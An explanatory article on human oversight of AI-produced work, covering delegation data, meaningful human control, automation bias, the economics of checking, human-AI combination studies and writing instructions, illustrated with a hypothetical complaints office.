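# Human oversight of automated work: instructing, checking, editing, choosing and rating what machines produce

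## What people still do when machines do the work

Human oversight of automated work means that a person supervises what a machine produces and has some authority to change it. Pilots and plant operators have worked this way for decades. Generative AI systems, which produce text, code and images on request, have brought this arrangement into ordinary offices, where the person who used to write a letter now tells the system what to write and reads the result. That person, the overseer, must answer for the machine's work. Lawmakers increasingly require an overseer for high-risk uses of AI, hoping that this person will catch the machine's mistakes. The evidence that overseers do so is mixed, according to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). In some of the research it reviews, operators caught the errors of automated systems, but in other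 cases people followed wrong outputs or overrode right ones.

In a hypothetical example, a firm receives 1,000 customer complaints a week. An AI system drafts a reply to each, and 20 of the drafts contain a serious error, such as promising a refund the firm does not owe or quoting another customer's address. The other 980 are fine to send. Because the system is usually right, an overseer who approved every draft unread would be right 98 percent of the time, but all 20 errors would reach customers.

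### The tasks and the positions

The overseer begins by instructing the machine, before any draft exists. A prompt is the instruction for one task, such as "answer this complaint and offer a replacement". Standing instructions are written rules, such as the firm's refund policy, that the system reads before every task. A single wrong deadline in the standing instructions could produce all 20 errors.

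Some systems also act. An agent is an AI system that uses tools over many steps: it might look up an order, pay a refund and send the letter. The firm can make it stop and ask before it pays, and the overseer then answers an approval prompt, a request for permission to take one action. (People who answer many of these in a row pay less attention to each, a decline known as approval fatigue.)

Review comes after the machine has finished a draft. The measure that matters is the catch rate, the share of real errors that the reviewer finds. A reviewer who finds 15 of 20 errors has a catch rate of 75 percent. Changing or rejecting what the machine proposed is called an override. Often the overseer edits a letter by rewriting a sentence or a sum, and so becomes partly its author. For a delicate complaint, the system may offer three versions of a reply for the overseer to choose from. Choosing which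 outputs the firm keeps or uses is called curation, and it doesn't help if all three versions misstate the policy.

Last, the overseer may rate a reply with a thumbs up or down. A rating is a preference signal, which is a human choice or correction that someone uses to train or adjust the system. It can improve later replies, but it doesn't help the customer who receives the rated one.

How much these tasks achieve depends on how closely the overseer is involved in each case. She may decide every case, so that no letter goes out without her approval. She may monitor the system as it sends letters and step in when something looks wrong. Or she may set the goals, let the system run and audit a sample of the results afterwards. At two minutes a draft, deciding every case takes about 33 hours a week, close to a full-time job. Auditing 50 letters picked at random takes 100 minutes. She finds an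 average of one serious error a week this way, but in about 35 weeks out of 100 she finds none, and the letters have already gone out when she checks them. She can still discover that a rule is wrong and correct it for all later letters.

### How much people hand over whole

The most detailed public figures on delegation come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It sorts a sample of its users' conversations into two groups. In "automation", the user hands over a task with little or no further input, or only sends back corrections. In "augmentation", the user and the system work on the task together, for instance by iterating on a draft. PPC Land, a marketing trade outlet, reported that augmentation made up 53 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's website for the general public, in February 2026, compared with 52 percent three months earlier.

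Delegation has been more common when software calls the model directly, through an API, than when people type in a chat window. In its 2025 figures, Anthropic classed 77 percent of business API use as automated. The March 2026 edition of its Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) reports that automation in API traffic has fallen sharply, though it still describes API workflows as far more likely to consist of plain directives. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified, so it may not mean that people are doing more of the work themselves.

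The latest edition, from June 2026, suggests that the system's autonomy depends a good deal on the product. Anthropic (2026) rated autonomy from 1 to 5 and found it higher in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, than in chat or in Cowork, its agent for office work, for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The choice of model explains only part of the gap in autonomy, which was 0.37 points across all conversations and still 0.26 among those that used the mid-range model Sonnet.

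These findings describe Claude's users, who are not a cross-section of the workforce. About 30 percent of the people who answered the June edition's survey worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which account for 4 percent of US employment. In February, 42 percent of Claude.ai conversations were personal. Built In's *AI Probably Won’t Take Your Job — But Someone Using it Might* reports that people who had used Claude for at least six months gave plain directives 29.4 percent of the time, compared with 38.1 percent for newer users. Perhaps people learn to delegate less with experience, but Anthropic warns that users who got poor results may have left.

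*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) uses different categories from Anthropic's. It classes 49 percent of messages from consumer accounts of OpenAI's chatbot as asking for information or advice, 40 percent as asking the system to produce something, and 11 percent as neither. The 40 percent is at best roughly comparable to Anthropic's automation share, because the data leave out business accounts and stop in mid-2025, and a request to produce something may open a long collaboration.

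By Anthropic's definition, close to half of chat use seems to be delegation, and agents seem to push the share up. It is harder to say how much of this is full delegation, because conversation logs don't show what people do with the output afterwards. A translator may go line by line through a translation classed as "automated", and someone may paste the result of a 13-round collaboration into an email without reading it. The complaints office resembles the API traffic, where Anthropic finds that automated support for billing and payment issues is common.

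### Present, but not in control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments agreed that people should keep such control over lethal force, but few could say what it consisted of. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to give engineers something they could design for. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, since a person there may have too little information, or nothing to do except press a button when a light comes on. From the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza they take the idea that people are responsible for an action when it comes from their own decision process and that process responds to reasons. They count the machine as part of that process and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

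The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Good results so far do not prove that it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well but turned out to be detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Meeting the condition depends on how the output would change if the facts changed. The complaints office could test this by taking a complaint about a parcel that arrived broken, changing only that fact, and checking whether the draft still grants the refund. A system that grants refunds to angry customers and refuses them to polite ones could agree with the refund policy in most weeks and still fail the tracking condition.

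Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also recognize that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. If these two kinds of understanding are split between people, there is a gap in responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate what the weapon can do.

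Sterz and colleagues begin with the overseer. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they call an overseer effective if and only if he or she has

- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to see a risk and know what would avert it;
- self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive;
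- fitting intentions, roughly the will to do the job properly.

On their account anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome.

Suppose a clerk now reviews the firm's queue. Each draft appears on her screen for 30 seconds and goes out unless she presses "reject", so she gets through the week's 1,000 letters in a little over eight hours. She sees the complaint and the draft but can't see the order record. When she rejects a draft, the same system writes another under the same instructions and sends it. She must explain every rejection in writing, and her bonus depends on speed.

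Officially, a person has looked at every letter, but the reject button is close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, one that only seems to let her change anything, because the replacement is likely to repeat the error. She also cannot tell whether a refund is due without the order record, so if 18 of the 20 errors concern refunds, she could spot only 2 even with perfect attention. Her attention will not be perfect. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a fleet of self-driving vehicles so uneventful to watch that a normal person's mind wanders, and eight hours of similar letters may have much the same effect. Her intentions may be excellent, but the firm pays her in a way that discourages her from acting on them. Sterz and colleagues note that a duty to report each override can discourage people from overriding, though accountability can also make them more careful. *Design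 Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) extends their account to job design, arguing that motivating and satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely.

Tracing also fails if the engineers know that the system never consults order records but assume that the clerk does, while the clerk knows that she is responsible for the letters but assumes that the system has checked them against the records.

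Another manager reads none of the system's letters before they are sent. She has restricted the system to confirming replacements and sends every refund dispute to her staff. She knows where it tends to go wrong, audits its letters and can switch it off. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept that she may be in control, because they think control does not require closeness in time or space. They also note that designers can keep a limited machine under control by simplifying its surroundings, as with separate lanes for self-driving cars.

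The two accounts differ on bad aims. Suppose the firm instructs the system to refuse valid claims because most customers will give up. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account implies that the system can still be under meaningful human control, because it tracks the reasons of the people who deployed it, even though those reasons are bad, and those people are to blame. Sterz and colleagues would call the oversight ineffective, because an overseer who goes along with this lacks fitting intentions. Their verdict seems more useful to a customer, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's seems more useful to a court looking for someone to hold responsible. Neither paper tests its conditions on working overseers, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how fully each condition must be met in a given setting.

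### Why well-placed overseers still miss errors

Even if the firm fixes all this and gives the clerk the order record, two minutes per draft and a working reject button, she still faces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite other evidence against it. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated this with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than those without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments showed it was wrong.

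Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system performs well, it is rational for people to turn to other tasks, and that they then grow careless after a long run without bad consequences. Laziness is therefore a poor explanation for weak checking. One remedy they discuss is to have people decide on their own answer before they see the machine's. That should help the clerk, but working out the right replies to 1,000 complaints in advance is a large part of the work the firm bought the system to avoid.

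In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with the tasks that the designers could not automate. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at this kind of monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened on the display. Taking over also requires skills that the operator no longer practises.

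At two minutes a draft, the clerk meets a serious error once every 100 minutes on average. Reading letters is more engaging than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit does not apply directly, but long stretches of acceptable drafts do little to prevent boredom. Bainbridge saw another problem, which gets worse as machines improve. A firm that installed the system because it applies the refund policy more consistently than clerks did is now asking a clerk to find the system's mistakes in applying that policy.

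## Deciding what to hand over and what to check

A clerk who misses most of the system's mistakes costs the firm as much as one who finds them. Whether her checks are worth paying for depends on how often the drafts are wrong, how many errors she catches and what an error costs once it reaches a customer. A check pays when

error probability × catch rate × loss per error > cost of the check.

The left side is the loss that one check prevents on average. In the complaints office 2 percent of drafts contain a serious error, and suppose each one that goes out costs the firm $500. A check with the order record open takes longer than the two minutes allowed so far. At six minutes, with a clerk whose time costs $40 an hour, it comes to $4. If she catches 60 percent of the errors, each check saves 0.02 × 0.60 × $500, or $6, and the firm is $2 better off. If she catches 14 percent, it saves $1.40,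 and the firm would do better to send the letters unread. She breaks even at 40 percent. A firm that has never estimated its clerk's catch rate, which a later section explains how to do, can't tell whether it gains or loses. (Rates that researchers have measured for agents' actions come up under supervision.)

The 2 percent is an average. Suppose the firm can pick out 100 letters a week, perhaps those about large refunds, that contain 10 of the 20 errors. The error probability is then 10 percent for these letters and about 1.1 percent for the other 900.

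| Letters checked each week | Catch rate | Errors caught | Loss prevented | Cost of checks | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 60% | 12 | $6,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| All 1,000 | 14% | 2.8 | $1,400 | $4,000 | −$2,600 |
| The 100 risky ones | 60% | 6 | $3,000 | $400 | $2,600 |
| The 100 risky ones | 14% | 1.4 | $700 | $400 | $300 |

With a good clerk, checking only the risky letters saves the firm $600 more than checking everything, because each check on the other 900 costs $4 and prevents only $3.33 of loss. Even the clerk who catches 14 percent of errors prevents enough loss on the risky letters to cover the cost of her checks. But with the good clerk, checking only the risky letters lets 14 errors a week reach customers instead of 8.

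The rule leaves out false alarms. If the clerk wrongly rejects 5 percent of the 980 good drafts and each rejection costs $20 in rework, the firm loses $980 a week, nearly half of what it gains by checking everything. The rule also leaves out delay, which matters to a customer waiting for a replacement. And it treats one loss of $10,000 as equal to twenty of $500, although the firm can often correct a wrong refund but can't take back a customer's address once it has sent it to a stranger. To prevent harm that can't be undone, a firm might reasonably pay for checks that fail the rule's test, or stop the system from including addresses at all.

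Counting harm to people outside the firm can change whether a check is worthwhile. Suppose each error costs the customer $200 on top of the firm's $500. Checking one of the 900 ordinary letters then prevents $4.67 in combined losses, which justifies the $4 cost of the check. The firm still skips the check because it counts only its own $500.

### Why firms may use work that nobody has verified

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build this gap between private and total loss into a model of a whole economy. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) They line up all tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. The cost of automating task *i* is

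c_A(i) = i / K,

where K combines computing power with reusable knowledge. Firms automate a task when this cost is below the human wage, w. The cost of verifying the result is

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S,

where t(i) is the time until the truth about the result comes out, and S is the checker's stock of experience. A compiler exposes some programming errors in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to show itself. People verify a task only when c_H is below B, the most that anyone will pay to verify it. For an average letter and a clerk who catches 60 percent of errors, the firm's B would be $6.

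Catalini and colleagues place tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to verify in a Safe Industrial Zone, and tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify in a Runaway Risk Zone. People keep the tasks that are expensive to automate, whether or not anyone can afford to verify them. More computing power makes more tasks cheap enough to automate, but in the core model it doesn't change t or S. If w is 1, firms automate half of all tasks when K is 0.5 and all of them when K reaches 1. If the share of tasks people can afford to verify stays at 60 percent, the other 40 percent are automated but unverified once K reaches 1.

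A firm may still use that unverified work, because it collects the savings at once and bears only part of the harm. In the letters example it bears $500 of every $700, about 71 percent. As this share falls toward zero, so does the amount of verification worth buying for the firm. One firm's checking also produces tools and precedents that benefit its competitors, so each firm has a reason to leave the checking to others. And customers who can't tell verified work from unverified work won't pay more for it. Catalini and colleagues would use strict liability and compulsory insurance to make firms bear more of the harm, which would raise B.

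The argument about incentives is convincing and depends little on the rest of the model, which makes stronger assumptions. In the production equation, machine work adds to useful capacity only if people can verify it within the budget, but 980 of the firm's 1,000 letters are fine whether or not anyone reads them. The model also treats each task as either verifiable within the budget or not. It doesn't include a catch rate, so it can't distinguish a clerk who finds 60 percent of the errors from one who finds 14 percent.

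Tying the cost of verification to how long the truth takes to come out makes sense for an investment fund, where nobody can know much sooner. It suits the complaints office poorly, because a customer might take a year to sue over a wrong refusal, but the clerk can check the refusal against the order record in six minutes. Catalini and colleagues argue that whoever approves the work carries the liability for the whole period and must be paid for carrying it. That payment is a real cost, but it is closer to an insurance premium than to the cost of a check.

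Whether more experienced checkers make verification cheaper depends on their wages. In the core model wages are fixed, so experience lowers the cost. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let expert pay rise faster than experience does, so verification gets more expensive as checkers improve. Building expertise, one of their main remedies, would then raise the cost of checking unless a larger supply of experts lowered their pay.

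They also assume that using AI to check AI gives false confidence, since the checker and the system it checks may share blind spots. That seems plausible, but how often it happens has to be measured, and they simply assume a high penalty for it. As evidence for the framework, they point out that the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can verify in seconds. But early models also happened to do these things well, so the pattern is weak support.

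### Person and machine against the better of the two

Work in the Safe Industrial Zone is safe only if human checking improves the result, and experiments suggest that it often doesn't. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. The pooled results are in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

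People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64), but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

| Combination compared with the better of the two | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks (choosing among fixed options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (open-ended output) | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
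| Cases where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Cases where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain for creation tasks rests on 34 results and may be zero, although the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. The gap between the last two rows is much larger. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with a study that used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people who saw the AI's answer 69 percent. On pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time and people who saw the AI's answer 90 percent. This is probably because, as Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize, people who are better at a task than the machine also know better when to overrule it.

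In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is roughly the clerk's position. When she checks refunds that the system handles more consistently than she does, she resembles the participants in the last row. The comparison isn't exact, because most firms employ an overseer to stop rare, expensive errors, and she could do that even if she slightly lowers average accuracy. The baseline is also hard to match in practice, because a manager has to choose between person and machine before knowing which will do better. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any one office.

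Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost no overlap in the studies they included. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results they collected, because few experiments measured the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 when they leave out eight outlying experiments. The hopeful result from 2024 for creation tasks remains uncertain, because their text doesn't give a separate figure for the second comparison on those tasks.

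This is a follow-up by the same three researchers, not an independent replication. AI agents did most of the work, including searching for studies, deciding which to include and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. A second AI, from a different family of models, agreed with 83 percent of the agents' decisions to include or exclude a paper based on its full text. Vaccaro and colleagues report that where the second AI disagreed, it couldn't get the full text.

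Both analyses suggest that dividing the work may do better than having a person second-guess the machine, though neither proves it. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to person and machine in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 data, experiments that divided the work tended to have better results relative to the better of person or machine alone, but they may also have differed in other ways.

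### Assigning each case to one or the other

Radiology should suit a combination of person and machine, because a doctor knows things about the patient that the machine doesn't. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Each radiologist read chest X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with an AI's estimated probability of each disease added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays but had no access to clinical histories. The researchers used the combined opinion of five experienced specialists as the correct diagnosis.

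Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, on average, even though the predictions were more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Confident predictions improved diagnoses, and uncertain ones made them worse. The radiologists moved their estimates toward the AI's, but they gave its prediction too little weight and treated it as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray as their own reading.

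To see why this second mistake matters, suppose a radiologist starts at even odds, and a shadow on the image moves her to three to one in favour of disease. The AI also reports three to one. If it used separate evidence, she can multiply the odds and reach nine to one, or 90 percent. If it reacted to the same shadow, its report adds nothing and she should stay at 75 percent. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, double counting can make the AI's help harmful, while giving the AI too little weight only wastes some of its value. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, develop a theory around the same mistake, in which the overlap between the person's information and the machine's helps determine whether advice improves or worsens decisions.

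Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They first circulated the study in 2023, and its AI is an image classifier from 2019.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky turned the idea into a method for assigning cases and tried it on online fact-checking. Participants judged statements true or false with the help of an AI's probability that each statement was true. The probabilities were calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the statements rated 90 percent likely to be true were true. The researchers measured how often people were right at each level of AI confidence, then compared this with how often the AI would have been right by itself. For example, if the AI is 95 percent sure and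 people who see that figure are right 90 percent of the time, the AI should decide those cases alone, but if it is 60 percent sure and people are right 70 percent of the time, people should decide.

The best policy in the study was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest, along with the AI's assessment. Withholding the assessment made almost no difference, so nearly all the benefit came from sorting the cases. When people had to make every decision, however, seeing the assessment helped considerably, and a red, yellow or green signal did about as well as the exact probability. In a second experiment, five such policies came within 1.6 percentage points of their predicted performance.

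People again gave the AI too little influence. The radiologists seemed to undervalue the AI, but here the main reason was that people trusted their own judgement too much. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. These results are compatible with the earlier finding that people follow wrong advice from a reliable aid, because the same person can accept a bad suggestion in one case and override a good one in the next.

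The participants used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues later estimated, without testing people again, what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026. People would still judge a substantial share of the statements, though much less than with GPT-4o, and overall accuracy would be only negligibly higher than if the AI decided everything. This suggests that a policy for dividing work can go out of date with the model it was built for. The result may not hold when the person has information that the machine lacks, as the radiologists did.

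A complaints office could use the system's confidence scores to decide which draft letters to read, but only if it knew that the scores were calibrated. If the standing instructions contained a wrong deadline, the drafts that repeated it would get high scores and all go unread. The office would still need to check a random sample of the high-scoring drafts.

### When checking costs as much as doing

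Relins and Birks make a more basic objection in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a July 2026 preprint about policing. With a narrow tool, such as one that produces a risk score, an officer uses what she knows about the situation to decide whether the score makes sense, without redoing the calculation. A general-purpose system instead writes the analysis that she would otherwise have written herself. To find an error in it, they argue, she must already know the right analysis or work it out, so she either didn't need the system's version or has to repeat the work it was supposed to save. A police force would then save work only to the extent that it gave up real review.

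Relins and Birks probably overrate narrow tools. The radiologists had a narrow classifier with a known record, and they had clinical information that it lacked. That is the division of labour Relins and Birks recommend, but the AI's help didn't improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average.

Checking is often much less work than doing, whereas the objection to general-purpose AI assumes the two take about the same effort. Finding an hour that suits twelve busy people may take an afternoon, but anyone can check in a few minutes that a proposed hour is free in all twelve calendars. Catalini and colleagues give the example of mathematical proofs, which a reader can verify without knowing how the machine found them. If a clerk takes 15 minutes to write a complaint letter, at a cost of $10, and 6 minutes to check one written by a machine, the firm saves $6 a letter even if the clerk checks every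 one. The saving disappears only as checking time approaches 15 minutes.

Relins and Birks could answer that a clerk who catches 60 percent of errors in six minutes does not provide the kind of review policing needs. That rate may be enough for catching wrong refunds, but it would be a poor standard for deciding whom to arrest.

Quick checks also tend to cover only part of what matters. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein of programming tasks, chosen because automatic tests could check whether the code worked. Code that passed the tests was often still unfit for use. Similarly, an officer can quickly compare each sentence in the summary of a witness statement with the original, but she has to read the whole statement to find out whether the system left something out, and that reading is most of the work the summary was meant to spare her.

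Relins and Birks doubt that a police force can decide in advance which work is high-stakes enough to need thorough checks and which can be let through. A summary of an incident may seem like a minor office convenience, but a supervisor might later use it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. The harm an error causes therefore depends on who reads the summary later and for what purpose, and the officer deciding whether to check it may not know either.

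## Writing instructions for the machine

An overseer who checks letters has to fix errors one letter at a time, whereas correcting a wrong rule in the standing instructions fixes all the later letters. Writing the instructions is her first chance to control the result, and often the one that takes the least work. But she can't write instructions that cover every complaint, so something else determines how the machine answers the ones she leaves out.

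### Why every instruction has gaps

Economists know this problem from contracts. An ideal contract would specify a hired person's duties and pay in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* why people can rarely, if ever, write one. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side means that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour during training, have gaps for much the same reasons.

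Most of those reasons apply to prompts too. Nobody thinks of every case in advance, and describing the rare ones takes time. Some conditions can't be applied because the system lacks the information it needs. It can't follow "refund customers who are telling the truth" if it can't tell who is, or apply a delivery deadline if it can't open the order record. People also leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later or want someone to decide when the case comes up.

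How much time to spend writing instructions depends on how often the firm will use them. A draft with a 2 percent chance of a $500 error has an expected loss of $10, the cost of 15 minutes of the clerk's time, so even a perfect prompt for one letter isn't worth more than that. Standing instructions apply to 1,000 letters a week, so spending four hours ($160) improving them is worthwhile if it prevents one such error.

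Custom and law fill many of the gaps in the instructions people give each other. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room with a person whose contract pays her only for the same task. If a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over, but the person walks around it because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms.

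A language model falls somewhere between the two. It has learned from a great deal of human writing and will usually answer a complaint politely without being told to. Where the user specifies nothing, the result depends on defaults set by the model's training and the vendor's standing instructions. Anthropic gives the example of a vendor that instructs its model always to use language a middle school student could understand. Such defaults are often good enough for tone, but they can't supply facts about the firm. A system that hasn't been given the firm's refund deadline may well write "30 days" because many shops use that figure, and a clerk who is skimming will find it plausible.

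Better defaults would not close every gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the boxes might contain medical equipment patients urgently need, or the vase might be sacred. Someone must have the authority to decide cases the contract doesn't cover. In the complaints office that can be the clerk, provided the machine is instructed to send her the right cases.

### One instruction, rewritten

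Suppose the firm first writes, "Reply politely to the complaint and offer a refund if appropriate." The words "if appropriate" leave the whole refund policy to the system's defaults. A usable version might look like this.

| Part | Text of the instruction | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Tell the customer what the firm will do about the complaint and by what date. Apply the refund policy in the same way whatever the tone of the complaint. | Soothing letters that settle nothing; refunds for angry customers and refusals for polite ones |
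| Limits | Offer a refund only if the order record shows delivery within the last 45 days. Never offer more than the customer paid. Never include an address. | Refunds the firm doesn't owe; a letter that reveals another customer's address |
| Exceptions | If the item arrived broken, ignore the 45-day limit and offer a refund or a replacement for up to a year. | Refusals that follow the general rule but reject a valid claim |
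| Example | A furious customer received a kettle 50 days ago. It works but is too loud. The reply apologizes for the disappointment, explains the time limit and refuses the refund. | Confusion about how tone, fault and deadline fit together |
| Cases to ask about | Write no reply if the order record is missing or contradicts the customer, if anyone was hurt, or if the refund would exceed $300. Send the case to the clerk with a one-sentence reason. | Guesses about missing facts; expensive or dangerous cases that look routine |

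The kettle is a useful example because it is a borderline case. A calm customer asking for a refund after 200 days would teach the system very little. A system that has seen only a refusal may refuse too often, so the firm should add an example in which it gives a refund, such as for an unwanted lamp that arrived 40 days ago.

The last row has a price. If it sends the clerk 80 letters a week and she takes 15 minutes to write each one, it uses up 20 hours, half of an ordinary working week. Raising the $300 threshold would save some of that time but let more expensive mistakes through. (An agent can also ask questions or submit a plan while it works, which the section on supervision takes up.)

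Before using the new version, the firm could run it on 50 old complaints for which it knows the right outcome. It could then check the tracking condition on the same complaints, for example by moving a delivery from day 44 to day 46. The test will probably turn up cases that nobody thought of, such as someone who received the kettle as a gift and so isn't in the order record. If gifts are common, the firm should add a rule for them. If they are rare, the clerk can handle them.

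### How much the instruction matters

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model. In December 2023 they showed each of 1,893 people a picture and asked them to reproduce it with an image generator. Participants had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and those with the closest matches earned a bonus. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which a language model, GPT-4, secretly rewrote each prompt first. Software scored how closely the images resembled the target.

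Without the rewriting, people using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2. This is a small gain, about 0.19 standard deviations. To find out where it came from, the researchers also ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, which let them split the gain in two:

- old prompts on the new model, minus old prompts on the old model: 0.0084;
- new prompts on the new model, minus old prompts on the new model: 0.0079.

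About half of the gain came from the better model, and the rest came from people changing their prompts once they saw what it could do. Their prompts were 24 percent longer than those written for DALL-E 2, mostly because they contained more description. Running these longer prompts through DALL-E 2 brought no significant benefit, presumably because the older model couldn't use the extra detail.

GPT-4's secret rewriting of participants' prompts wiped out 58 percent of the gain. GPT-4 often added details or shifted the meaning, which may produce a more attractive picture but not a more faithful copy. This result is uncomfortable for an overseer because the participants chose their words carefully, but the image model received different ones. A firm that buys a system should ask whether the vendor's software changes its instructions before they reach the model.

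Both models are now several generations old, and the experiment covered one upgrade and one task, in which everyone could see the target. Whether instructions still matter as much depends on what better models make up for. Jahani and colleagues offer a simple theory. The quality of the result is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx),

where θ is the model's capacity, s the user's skill and x the effort she puts into the prompt. If each unit of effort costs k, her best choice of effort gives a quality of 1 − k/(θs). Take k = 0.1 and a model with a capacity of 0.5. A user with a skill of 1 reaches 0.8 and a user with a skill of 0.5 reaches 0.6. With a model of capacity 1, they reach 0.9 and 0.8, so the gap between them halves. The data agree with this prediction, since weaker participants gained more from the upgrade.

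Some later evidence supports this. Guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourages users to give the model a role, such as "tax expert". Knowledge at Wharton's *Why you shouldn't ask chatbots to act like an expert* reports that this matters less with today's models than people once assumed, and suggests that firms may gain more from how they use AI than from how they prompt it. This weakens the case for tricks of wording but not for giving the system information, because a model in the role of a refund specialist still doesn't know the firm's deadline.

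*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026) reports a bargaining experiment in which differences between people could persist when AI agents acted on their instructions. The paper treats the prompt as an incomplete contract. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used Toyota on their behalf, once as buyer and once as seller. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal divided $4,000 between them. Without a deal, both got nothing. Participants earned a bonus for a larger share and could run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions.

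Everyone therefore had the same goal, yet the results varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other directly. Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk by Imas that is also titled *Agentic Interactions*, attributes 73 percent of the variation to who had written the instructions. Differences between the prompts accounted for 63 percent, and measured traits such as demographics and negotiating experience for 17 percent. These two shares overlap, so they add up to more than 73 percent. The agents had no information about their authors' traits, so the traits must have affected the results through the prompts. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own goal "machine fluency", and they found that better models made little difference.

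The difference between the tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the theory that better models narrow the gap. An image model can make up for a clumsy description of a picture, but a negotiating agent needs a strategy. If the person instructing it hasn't supplied a good one, a more capable model may carry out a poor one more competently. Better prompts would also help a complaints office less than the 73 percent suggests, because in a negotiation one side's gain is the other's loss. If everyone wrote better instructions, the average result would improve only to the extent that fewer deals fell through.

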